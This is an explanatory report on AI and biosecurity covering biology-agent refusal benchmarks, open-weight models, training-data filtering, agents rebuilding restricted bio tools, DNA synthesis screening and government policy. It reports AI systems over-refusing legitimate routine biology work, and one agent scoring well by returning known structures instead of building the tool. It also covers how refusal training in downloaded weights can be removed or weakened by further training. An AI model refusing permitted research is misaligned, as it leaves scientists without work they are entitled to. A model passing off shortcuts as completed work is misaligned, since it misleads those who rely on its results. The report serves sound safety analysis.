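In RefusalBench, the name of the protein or organism reveals the danger. Wintermute and colleagues made the test harder. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks containing a hazard that is not apparent from the wording of the request. A model working as an agent has to examine the biology to discover the hazard. The team tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use tools, and ran each task three times.

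The systems refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones, depending on the combination. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Systems that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. Stricter systems therefore gave some extra protection against hidden hazards, but only by refusing legitimate work at an even higher rate.

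The hazardous tasks contained few alarming words by design, while many of the routine ones mentioned pathogens or immunity. Filters that respond to vocabulary were therefore bound to do badly. The result doesn't mean that companies block more scientists than attackers in everyday use, where attackers may well use alarming words, especially if they are novices. Wintermute and colleagues also stress that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe, so a cautious developer might want its model to refuse some of them. Several of the researchers work at LatchBio, whose platform ran the tests and which stands to gain if AI agents can finish biological work without interruption.

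Even so, most of the benchmark's false alarms for GPT-5.5 came from the provider's filter, which blocked 40% of the routine tasks before they reached the model. The model refused another 4%. Filters at that stage act on the request as written, whereas the model could have opened the attached data and worked out what the task involved.

In a second version of the test, Wintermute and colleagues asked the models to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when they were just given the task. But GPT-5.5 also refused more legitimate work. In one configuration, its own refusals of routine tasks rose to 20%, on top of the 40% that the filter had already blocked. The filters blocked so many runs that few of the models' own decisions were left to study, so the benefit of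 letting models reason about danger is unproven. The test also used models older than Fable 5 and GPT-6.

False alarms will matter more as biologists give AI agents longer projects. A person who is refused can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but an agent refused at one stage may have to abandon the project. If each stage of a ten-stage project carried an independent 10% risk of refusal, about 35% of projects would reach the end (0.9¹⁰). Weidener and colleagues cite an experiment with protein-design tools in which three of six frontier models refused every task.

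A researcher whose legitimate requests are refused can switch to a model that refuses less. Some of those models come from companies with weaker safeguards, so more careful developers lose paying customers to them. Over-refusal is therefore partly a safety problem as well as a nuisance, because it rewards companies for having weaker safeguards.

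## Open-weight models and uneven protection

Safeguards on the leading closed models protect the public only from people who use those models. If Claude or ChatGPT refuses a request, the user can turn to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. By December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one on general tests. Safeguards on closed models still keep the newest abilities from many would-be attackers until open-weight models catch up, but for each new level of ability, that protection may last only a few months.

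### Why nobody can enforce a downloaded model's refusals

A downloaded model runs on machines that the user owns or rents, so its developer's classifiers and account monitoring don't cover it. The developer doesn't see the requests or know who is making them.

Refusal training is stored in a model's weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets it but can also change it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) treats the model's refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it, because the testers only varied their prompts and did not modify the model.

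A developer also can't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Over three months in 2026, SecureBio found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous biology prompts rose by almost 30% after Google added a filter on its side, with no increase in refusals of harmless prompts. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused less often over the same period, so central control can weaken protection as well as strengthen it. Neither kind of change reaches a downloaded copy of an open-weight model unless its user wants it.

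Open-weight models tend to refuse less, even before anyone alters them. SecureBio tested 52 models on 542 expert-written prompts. The most cautious model refused almost all the dangerous prompts, while every open-weight model refused fewer than half. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so its test does not measure how much they would help. Still, a weaker model that answers everything can be more dangerous than a stronger one that usually refuses, as in the earlier hypothetical example of two models.

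### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates the lag using scores on a general index. It finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high as a given open-weight model, then counts the days since that closed model came out. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

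The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Raschka counts only models the public can use, so the lag behind the companies' unreleased models is probably longer.

Other methods give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen, so public benchmarks may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

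None of these figures is specific to biology, where the lag could be longer or shorter. A developer that concentrates on programming may let its models fall further behind in biology, and one that filters biology out of its training data would widen the lag on purpose. But open-weight models have less catching up to do where closed models have barely improved, as in predicting how new biological designs behave.

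CAISI's results show how much the lag can vary by subject. Overall, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. It scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 on graduate-level science questions (91.4% to 90.9%) but much lower on rewriting programs in another language (41.7% to 60.7%). The science scores are so close to the maximum that they could hide a real difference in ability.

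The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Nobody appears to have published a similar series for biology. The closest is a finding by the nonprofit SaferAI, reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and the model refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. SaferAI's estimate of the lag is rough, covers one model, and combines two fields.

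Although estimates of the lag between closed and open-weight models are rough, anyone can probably now download a model about as good at biology as those that prompted the precautions of mid-2025. If no open-weight model had yet matched them, the lag in biology would have to be more than 16 months, and none of the general or cyber estimates is longer than ten months. Novices got no significant benefit from such models in the laboratory trial. But closed models have since become better at giving practical advice, and open-weight models may already have made much of the same progress.

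### What developers publish about biological testing

Outsiders could measure the lag in biology more easily if all developers reported comparable tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish biological test results and describe their safeguards, though earlier reviews found gaps in the detail. Ho and Berg found that by mid-2025 Meta had also published some results, but xAI and DeepSeek had published none.

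The record has improved since then for at least one of them. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists Meta and xAI with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as companies that cited its tests in model reports or risk frameworks. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Amazon are not on the list. A citation in a framework discloses less than a score for a particular model, because readers can't see how the model did.

Independent comparisons have also omitted some important developers. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies in detail. For Anthropic, it lists long virology tasks built with SecureBio, tests against two of the company's safety levels, and final tests on the released version of the model. Neither this comparison nor Ho and Berg's covers Moonshot or Amazon, which now make the leading Chinese and American open-weight models.

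Some Chinese institutions publish work on AI risk. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), for example, covers seven areas, including biological and chemical risks. But according to The Next Web, Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, and CAISI notes that the company reported no results for the model's safeguards. A company may still test its models without publishing anything.

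Open-weight developers have recently been more careful about hacking. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October, AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive cyber skills before releasing it. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of how it measured and reduced these skills frank and unusual for a model launch. These cases show that a company can test for a dangerous skill and act on the result before releasing the weights, which would also be possible in biology.

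### Filtering the training data

Filtering hazardous text out of the training data is the main safeguard that travels with the weights without depending on refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology in two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms associated with hazardous biology. Any document with fewer than two of them stayed in, which cleared more than 90% of the collection.
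2. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to be hazardous. Those above a set limit came out.

The second stage used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a cruder filter that skipped this stage and removed every document the keyword search flagged. In the last phase of training, it removed 9.4% of documents, compared with 5.0% when both stages were used. The second stage therefore classified nearly half of the flagged documents as acceptable science.

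O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about hazardous biology when they had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge. The researchers then trained the models further on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text related to biological threats. The protection from filtering withstood this training, lasting more than ten times as long as safeguards added after the original training.

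Safeguards added after training quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the models further on ordinary encyclopaedia articles. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore weaken such safeguards unintentionally. Filtering remained effective after this kind of training because the model had no hidden knowledge to recover.

### The limits of filtering

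A filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages containing the answers, the models answered well. They point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need much help from the model. This applies more to a specialist than to a novice, who may need the model to explain the passage. A second safeguard, added after training, made the models much worse at using such passages. But none of the defences held when the researchers combined supplied passages with further training.

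This limit could be useful to developers of closed models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter its model and keep the dual-use knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users can consult. The developer of an open-weight model cannot control what users supply to the model in this way.

The resistance to further training is also modest in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not many, and that anyone able to start retraining a model could probably continue longer. They expect a shortage of high-quality hazardous text to be a bigger obstacle than computing power, but they did not measure how big an obstacle it is.

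Their models were also small and weak. The researchers stopped once the unfiltered model answered half of the WMDP biology questions correctly, far fewer than GPT-4 did in 2024. A frontier model reasons much better and may be able to infer some of the removed material from the biology that remains. This experiment doesn't show how well filtering would work in a model the size of Kimi K3.

Later researchers have tried to make filtering more precise or more durable:

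- *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted material often appears in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents can discard good data. Its approach is to filter individual tokens instead.
- *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to confine unwanted knowledge to part of a model so that developers can remove it. The largest model in the tests had only 254 million parameters, and the method probably shares filtering's weakness to supplied information.
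- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the data and also actively suppressed the unwanted knowledge during training. With a billion-parameter model, an attacker would need over 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone.

The last result is the most striking, but Glarou and Jaggi used general medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous biology, and no developer would want to remove general medical knowledge from a real product. Hazardous biology is a much smaller target and harder to separate from related knowledge. Researchers also disagree about why filtered models resist retraining. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that the gap in *Deep Ignorance* may partly reflect how a model's internal numbers are arranged, not only what the filter removed.

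Filtering also has to happen before the main training, so it is hard to add later. Maier describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as built on the same base as Kimi K3, with most of the changes made in later training. A developer that updates its models this way would have to repeat the main training, the most expensive part of the work, to filter the base model's data.

Most frontier developers do some basic data filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. But O'Brien and colleagues found that the companies that mentioned filtering gave no precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell which open-weight models have this protection or how strong it is.

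### Rebuilding restricted biological tools

Some developers of specialised biological AI tools withhold their code and weights for commercial reasons or to prevent misuse. AI agents that write software could weaken this safeguard by building substitutes. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, tested how close agents are to doing this by asking four of them to rebuild selected functions of three published tools.

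Each agent had 12 hours on one graphics processor, no internet access, and either the summary or the full text of the paper describing the tool. The researchers also supplied training data. They scored each rebuilt tool as a percentage of the original's performance on one measure, so 100% means it did as well. These are the averages of three attempts with the full paper:

| Agent | Closed tool for designing molecules | Open tool for protein sequences | Open tool for protein structures |
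|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6% (not a real rebuild) |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T (open-weight) | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |

The tool in the first column is the only one whose code and weights are unavailable, which makes its result look alarming. But it was also the simplest of the three, and its score measures only whether the molecules were chemically valid, not whether they would do anything useful. The protein-sequence results are more informative, although in 17 of the 24 attempts the agent showed some sign of remembering details of the original, which has been public since 2022.

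No agent clearly rebuilt the most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol scored well by returning known structures instead of training a model to generate new ones. The time limit may explain some of the failures, since the tool's published training code also scored zero under the same conditions.

The attempts cost an average of $13 to $31 each, depending on the tool, so price would deter hardly anyone. Refusals by the best closed models would deter hardly anyone either, because although Claude Fable 5 refused the task, the open-weight model Kimi K3 did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on the protein-sequence tool. This result is also limited evidence that open-weight models are close behind in at least one biology-related skill.

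Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding a tool's code does not by itself control access to its capabilities. Publishing less about a tool may not help much either, because agents that saw only the summary scored just 7.7 points lower on the protein-sequence tool. Controlling access to training data may work better. Every agent received the data, so the study doesn't show that anyone could rebuild a tool without it, and the researchers call for more work on restricting access to sensitive data.

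An attacker might not need to rebuild a tool from scratch, because many are already openly available. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn that agents could also modify existing tools. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) adds that agents may increasingly coordinate several tools across a whole project. Developers have begun to filter the training data of open biological models too, but *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that nobody had fully assessed whether this filtering remains effective after someone trains the model further.

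Restricting a tool also has a drawback for safety. Teran notes that limited access can make it harder for outsiders to see what a model can do, which complicates decisions about how to govern it.

### The argument over open release

Open-weight models let researchers study and improve safeguards without a company's permission. O'Brien and colleagues released their own models for this purpose, and note that openness also brings transparency and spreads power. Biologists can use an open model when a closed one refuses their legitimate questions, and a laboratory can run one on its own computers so that unpublished data stays there.

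Supporters also argue that open models help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the breach that led OpenAI to start rewriting its safety rules. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says systems that stop one attack can help fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders, and he says developers "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

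Delangue's argument is weaker in biology than in computing. A company can sometimes fix a software flaw within hours and send the fix to every user. A vaccine takes months to develop at best, and then people have to make, distribute and accept it. Open models may speed up some of that work, but defenders still need clinical trials and regulatory approval, and attackers don't.

The best argument for releasing a particular open-weight model is that the release changes little if an equally capable model is already available to download. That may well be true of most open-weight models, which are less capable than the best one. It doesn't apply to a model that sets a new open-weight record for biological capability, because its release gives everyone access to a more capable model than they could get before, and nobody can recall it if later tests show that it helps people cause harm.

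*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for a path between fully open and fully closed models. Z.ai took such a path with GLM-5.3, giving selected security partners access before it released the weights to the public. A two-week delay is long enough to fix some software, but it would do little to prepare a health service. A longer delay would give governments more time, though competitors might release a similar model in the meantime. To judge whether waiting is worthwhile, a developer would need to test the model's biological capability before publishing the weights and compare it with that of the best model people can already download.

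## Protection outside the model

Someone who gets dangerous help from a model still needs materials, has to do the work without anyone noticing, and can cause a catastrophe only if health services fail to contain the outbreak. Barriers at these points work whichever model the person used, so they could stop people whom the models' safeguards miss, including users of downloaded models. But most of the new barriers governments had announced by December 2026 will not take full effect until 2027 or 2028.

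### How synthesis screening works

Biologists often order DNA instead of making it themselves. They send the sequence as text to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, call this step a critical control point because it turns a design on a computer into a physical molecule.

In synthesis screening, a DNA supplier makes two checks. Its software compares each order with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. If either check flags the order, staff can ask questions, refuse the order or tell the authorities.

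Most suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to make both checks, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. Membership is voluntary, and a supplier that skips the checks saves money because the software raises many false alarms that people have to review.

Screening misses some dangerous orders, and AI models already score well on SecureBio's test of evading it, so the software has to keep improving as the models do. Screening is still a valuable extra layer, because a trick that gets past a chatbot's filter doesn't help with a supplier's check on the buyer.

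### Who has to screen orders

No American law yet requires every supplier of synthetic nucleic acids to screen orders. The federal government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, 2026). In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 90 days. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

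Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must use approved suppliers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesisers, which are machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that an approved supplier must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. The supplier must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

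The biggest improvement is outside verification. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that the old system relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves. NIST will now set standards and test suppliers by trying to defeat their checks. A researcher who violates the policy can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution.

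But the policy applies to federally funded buyers, who are the least likely to attack anyone. About 25% of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, and a lone attacker is even less likely than a pathogen researcher to have a federal grant. The policy protects the public from a lone attacker only if suppliers choose to screen all their customers. Kevin Esvelt hopes it will encourage them to, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in Science. NTI thinks suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may do this, but that those with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost.

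Bipartisan bills in both houses of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the gap. In June 2026 life scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for compulsory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Their companies would give up little, since DNA suppliers would do the screening. Support from DNA manufacturers is therefore more telling, although those that already screen would benefit if their competitors had to do the same.

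State legislators have proposed rules too, including California's Assembly Bill 1864. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* welcomes California's effort but argues that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer.

The United Kingdom published screening guidance in October 2024, but suppliers don't have to follow it. In August 2026, The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported that ministers were considering legislation. The legislation might require laboratories to screen customers and orders, according to Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026).

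The European Union has no binding screening rule in force either. A proposed Biotech Act, dated 16 December 2025, would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU to screen. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report that fines could reach 5% of a company's annual global revenue. They expect the act to be adopted in 2027. Some national laws cover part of the problem. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that France, for instance, has added synthetic DNA to its lists of regulated materials but hasn't told suppliers how to screen orders.

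Coverage elsewhere is uneven. China has no national screening policy, though its largest suppliers have joined the industry consortium. Many suppliers in low- and middle-income countries are also not required to screen, according to *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026).

American rules can still affect foreign suppliers, because many want American customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States buys 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA and that domestic requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. The estimate of half assumes the rules cover the whole American market, but the November policy covers only federally funded buyers, so it will probably affect a much smaller share.

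### The cost and burden of screening

The best available estimate of costs and benefits is for Europe. *Closing the implementation gap* (Peresson and Stadler, 2026) cites a RAND Europe analysis that compared three policies over ten years. The analysis valued the benefits of compulsory EU-wide screening at €4.6 billion a year, or about €6 in avoided losses for every euro spent, and those of voluntary measures at only €193 million a year.

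These figures imply that compulsory screening would cost very roughly €800 million a year. The benefits depend on how often attacks would otherwise happen and how much damage they would do, and nobody can estimate either reliably. The analysis therefore gives stronger support for preferring compulsory to voluntary screening than for the claim that the benefits would be six times the cost.

Small suppliers would find compliance hardest, since a large company can spread the cost over many more orders. Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation could entrench the biggest firms, and recommend independent screening services that small suppliers can use instead of building their own. Peresson and Stadler suggest grants, technical help and more time for small firms.

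The American policy also gives NIST a lot of work without guaranteeing the money for it. 王 reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University says the agency has little time and uncertain funding. Esvelt expects a much heavier workload for the biosafety officers who oversee laboratories. Because one researcher's mistake can count against a whole university, some institutions may add their own checks, which would slow legitimate research further.

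Even people working to expand screening don't expect it to be complete soon. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the targets that Sentinel Bio supports for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests, while DNA would remain cheap and easy for legitimate buyers to get. If the 90% refers to suppliers that screen, meeting both targets exactly would mean that 72% of all suppliers screen reliably (0.8 × 0.9). That would seriously hinder a careless attacker but would be less dependable against a persistent one.

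### What governments require of AI developers

Laws on AI developers don't stop anyone from ordering DNA, but they can make a company look for biological danger and report what it finds. The main measures differ in whether they require testing, outside scrutiny or only disclosure:

| Measure | Date | Tests of models | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No set tests; companies publish and follow their own plans | Not required |
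| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No set tests; companies publish their own plans | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Broadly similar to California | Required every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025 | Required for the most powerful models | The code calls for outside evaluations, with exceptions |
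| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Voluntary independent assessments | Companies promise to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 |

California's law covers expert-level help with biological weapons if that help could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a plan for managing such risks, report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days. Developers choose their own tests, but the state can fine a company that breaks its published plan. A company can weaken its plan if it publishes and explains the change.

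New York's law requires faster reporting. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation go up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. Embarrassment may deter companies this large more than the fine does.

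Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These audits may not include new biological testing, because an auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedures without checking whether those procedures would detect a dangerous model.

European law goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. This duty also covers very capable open-weight models. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its signatories must assess the risk of biological weapons. They must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company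 can't find an evaluator. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the law's requirements in some other way.

Companies signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight. The accord leaves companies largely free to decide what their safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on.

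Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Amazon, which makes the leading American open-weight model, is not among these companies. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies are to choose their auditors before those standards exist.

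The federal government has also tightened oversight of biological research. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk life-science research that calls for monitoring dangers from AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, said the policy rests partly on the principle that some research is too risky to pursue. This kind of oversight could help guard against misuse by trained biologists at established institutions, whom a chatbot's safeguards may not stop.

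### Triggers for action

Raj Panjabi wants governments to decide in advance which events should trigger a response. In 2023, when bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia, the US national security adviser asked him whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi's team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained transmission between people. They checked data from nearby emergency rooms, found no unusual rise in cases and advised waiting. Having an agreed trigger kept them from overreacting, and would have made a real emergency harder to dismiss.

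For AI and biology, he proposes three triggers, each with a response:

1. Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement. Independent evaluators should test models before release.
2. Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern or runs it through an automated laboratory. Biological design tools should mark their output so that others can trace it.
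3. AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. Governments should expand screening at DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and makers of benchtop machines.

This would be better than waiting for an attack, but at least two of Panjabi's responses have to be in place before the trigger. Without independent testing, nobody may notice that a model has given a beginner an expert's judgement. A supplier also may not know that AI generated the sequence in an order unless there is a way to trace AI designs. Governments therefore need to build these systems in advance and use the trigger to decide when to tighten the rules.

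The trigger on hands-on experience also depends on slow evidence, since a trial like Active Site's takes months to run and months more to report. Panjabi doesn't specify how large an effect would count, so officials could still argue over whether AI had reduced the need for experience "substantially".

Tracing is at an early stage. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind proof of concept that watermarks AI-generated proteins without degrading their function. It can help only if the developer of a design tool adds the watermark. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which 61.5% of the biological AI tools classified as potentially dangerous were fully open-source, so no single company could make all users of those tools adopt watermarking.

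### Roadmaps for governments

A RAND report of August 2026 proposes nine measures against a range of possible attackers. The measures would limit access to dangerous information and materials, detect misuse early and deter attacks (Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). Steph Guerra, who led the report, told Axios that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. She wants several layers of protection that reinforce one another.

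The most disputed measure is restricting access to biological data. Scientists share much of this data freely to make discoveries and develop treatments, so restrictions could slow medical research. Guerra therefore proposes large public projects to produce useful data, with tiered access to the most dangerous datasets. The ReproBAIT experiment, in which AI agents rebuilt biological tools, strengthens her case for limiting access to data, because withholding a tool's code did little to stop agents that had suitable training data. But restrictions wouldn't remove the copies people already have, and somebody would have to decide which scientists get access.

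Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes binding rules for developers. The rules would apply to companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, and publish a risk report at least every six months. They would also have to start regularly engaging an independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage.

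The evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report, have access to its most capable models and publish a review. To discourage companies from picking lenient evaluators, a government agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to companies. The agency might also have the power to fine a company or block its next release. Because this power could be abused, Anthropic suggests possible limits, such as requiring the agency to go to court or to act only on specified violations.

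This would be much stronger than California's law, which leaves testing largely to the companies. It would also require far more evaluators than exist now, and Anthropic acknowledges that the profession is immature. An American law would have little power over a foreign developer whose weights are already available to download. The voluntary alternative is even weaker because, as Bettelheim and Owens note, AI companies are not required to consult federal officials about risks.

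### Detection and medical response

If an attacker gets past every other barrier, early detection can still limit the harm. Suppose an outbreak starts with one infected person and infections double every five days. There would be 16 infections after 20 days and 256 after 40. Detecting the outbreak 20 days sooner would leave health workers with a sixteenth as many cases to find and isolate.

Anthropic recommends surveillance that can detect any unusual pathogen, not just those on a list. It also wants governments to pay for laboratories that can trace the source of an attack. Tracing may deter a state that fears retaliation, but it will matter less to an attacker who doesn't expect to survive or doesn't mind being identified.

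For the response, it recommends these preparations, among others:

- stockpiles of reusable respirators for essential workers, and factories that can quickly make more
- better protection against airborne infection in hospitals, schools and transport hubs
- antiviral medicines that work against many viruses
- flexible vaccine factories, and plans for clinical trials that are ready before an outbreak

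These measures would also save lives in a natural pandemic, so they would be worth considering even if AI never contributed to an attack. They don't require anyone to predict which model will become dangerous. But Anthropic says surveillance systems and stockpiles take years to build. It describes its list as priorities rather than finished policies, and gives no costs.

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the ability to detect, trace and recover from an attack as a way to discourage one, and uses COVID-19 as a stress test of existing monitoring. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

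In July 2026 the UK government announced a new approach to biological surveillance in the Cabinet Office's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) concludes that the US biosecurity system is structurally unable to detect and respond to certain kinds of threat. Mehta and Hopkins add that staff and budget cuts have stalled important biosecurity work at the health department.

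### Policy deadlines and model releases

In 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 on 17 November, or one model every two to three months. Replacing the American screening framework took 18 months from the president's order, and the new policy will not be fully in force until October 2027. At its 2026 pace, OpenAI will release four or five more models before then.

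The delay also postponed protections that officials had already designed. Stricter screening was due to begin on 13 October 2026 under the 2024 framework. The replacement policy will not fully apply to federal buyers until October 2027.

Legislation to cover everyone else will take longer. When Panjabi wrote in October 2026, the Senate bill had not moved since January. NTI hopes Congress will pass a combined bill early in the session that begins in January 2027, and proposes giving the Commerce Department a year to write the rules. Even on that schedule, mandatory screening for the whole American market would be unlikely before 2028.

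Rules for AI developers have sometimes taken effect faster. SB 53 took effect about three months after California's governor signed it, and the White House accord gave companies about three months to hire auditors. Illinois signed its law in July 2026, but audits don't begin until about a year and a half later. Governments can require disclosure quickly because companies already have something to publish, whereas audits and verified screening need new standards and trained staff.

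Counting releases exaggerates the problem, because some new models, such as GPT-6.2, are hardly better at biology than their predecessors. A screening rule also continues to apply when a new model comes out. The number of releases matters less than whether protections outside the models are ready by the time dangerous capabilities become available without safeguards.

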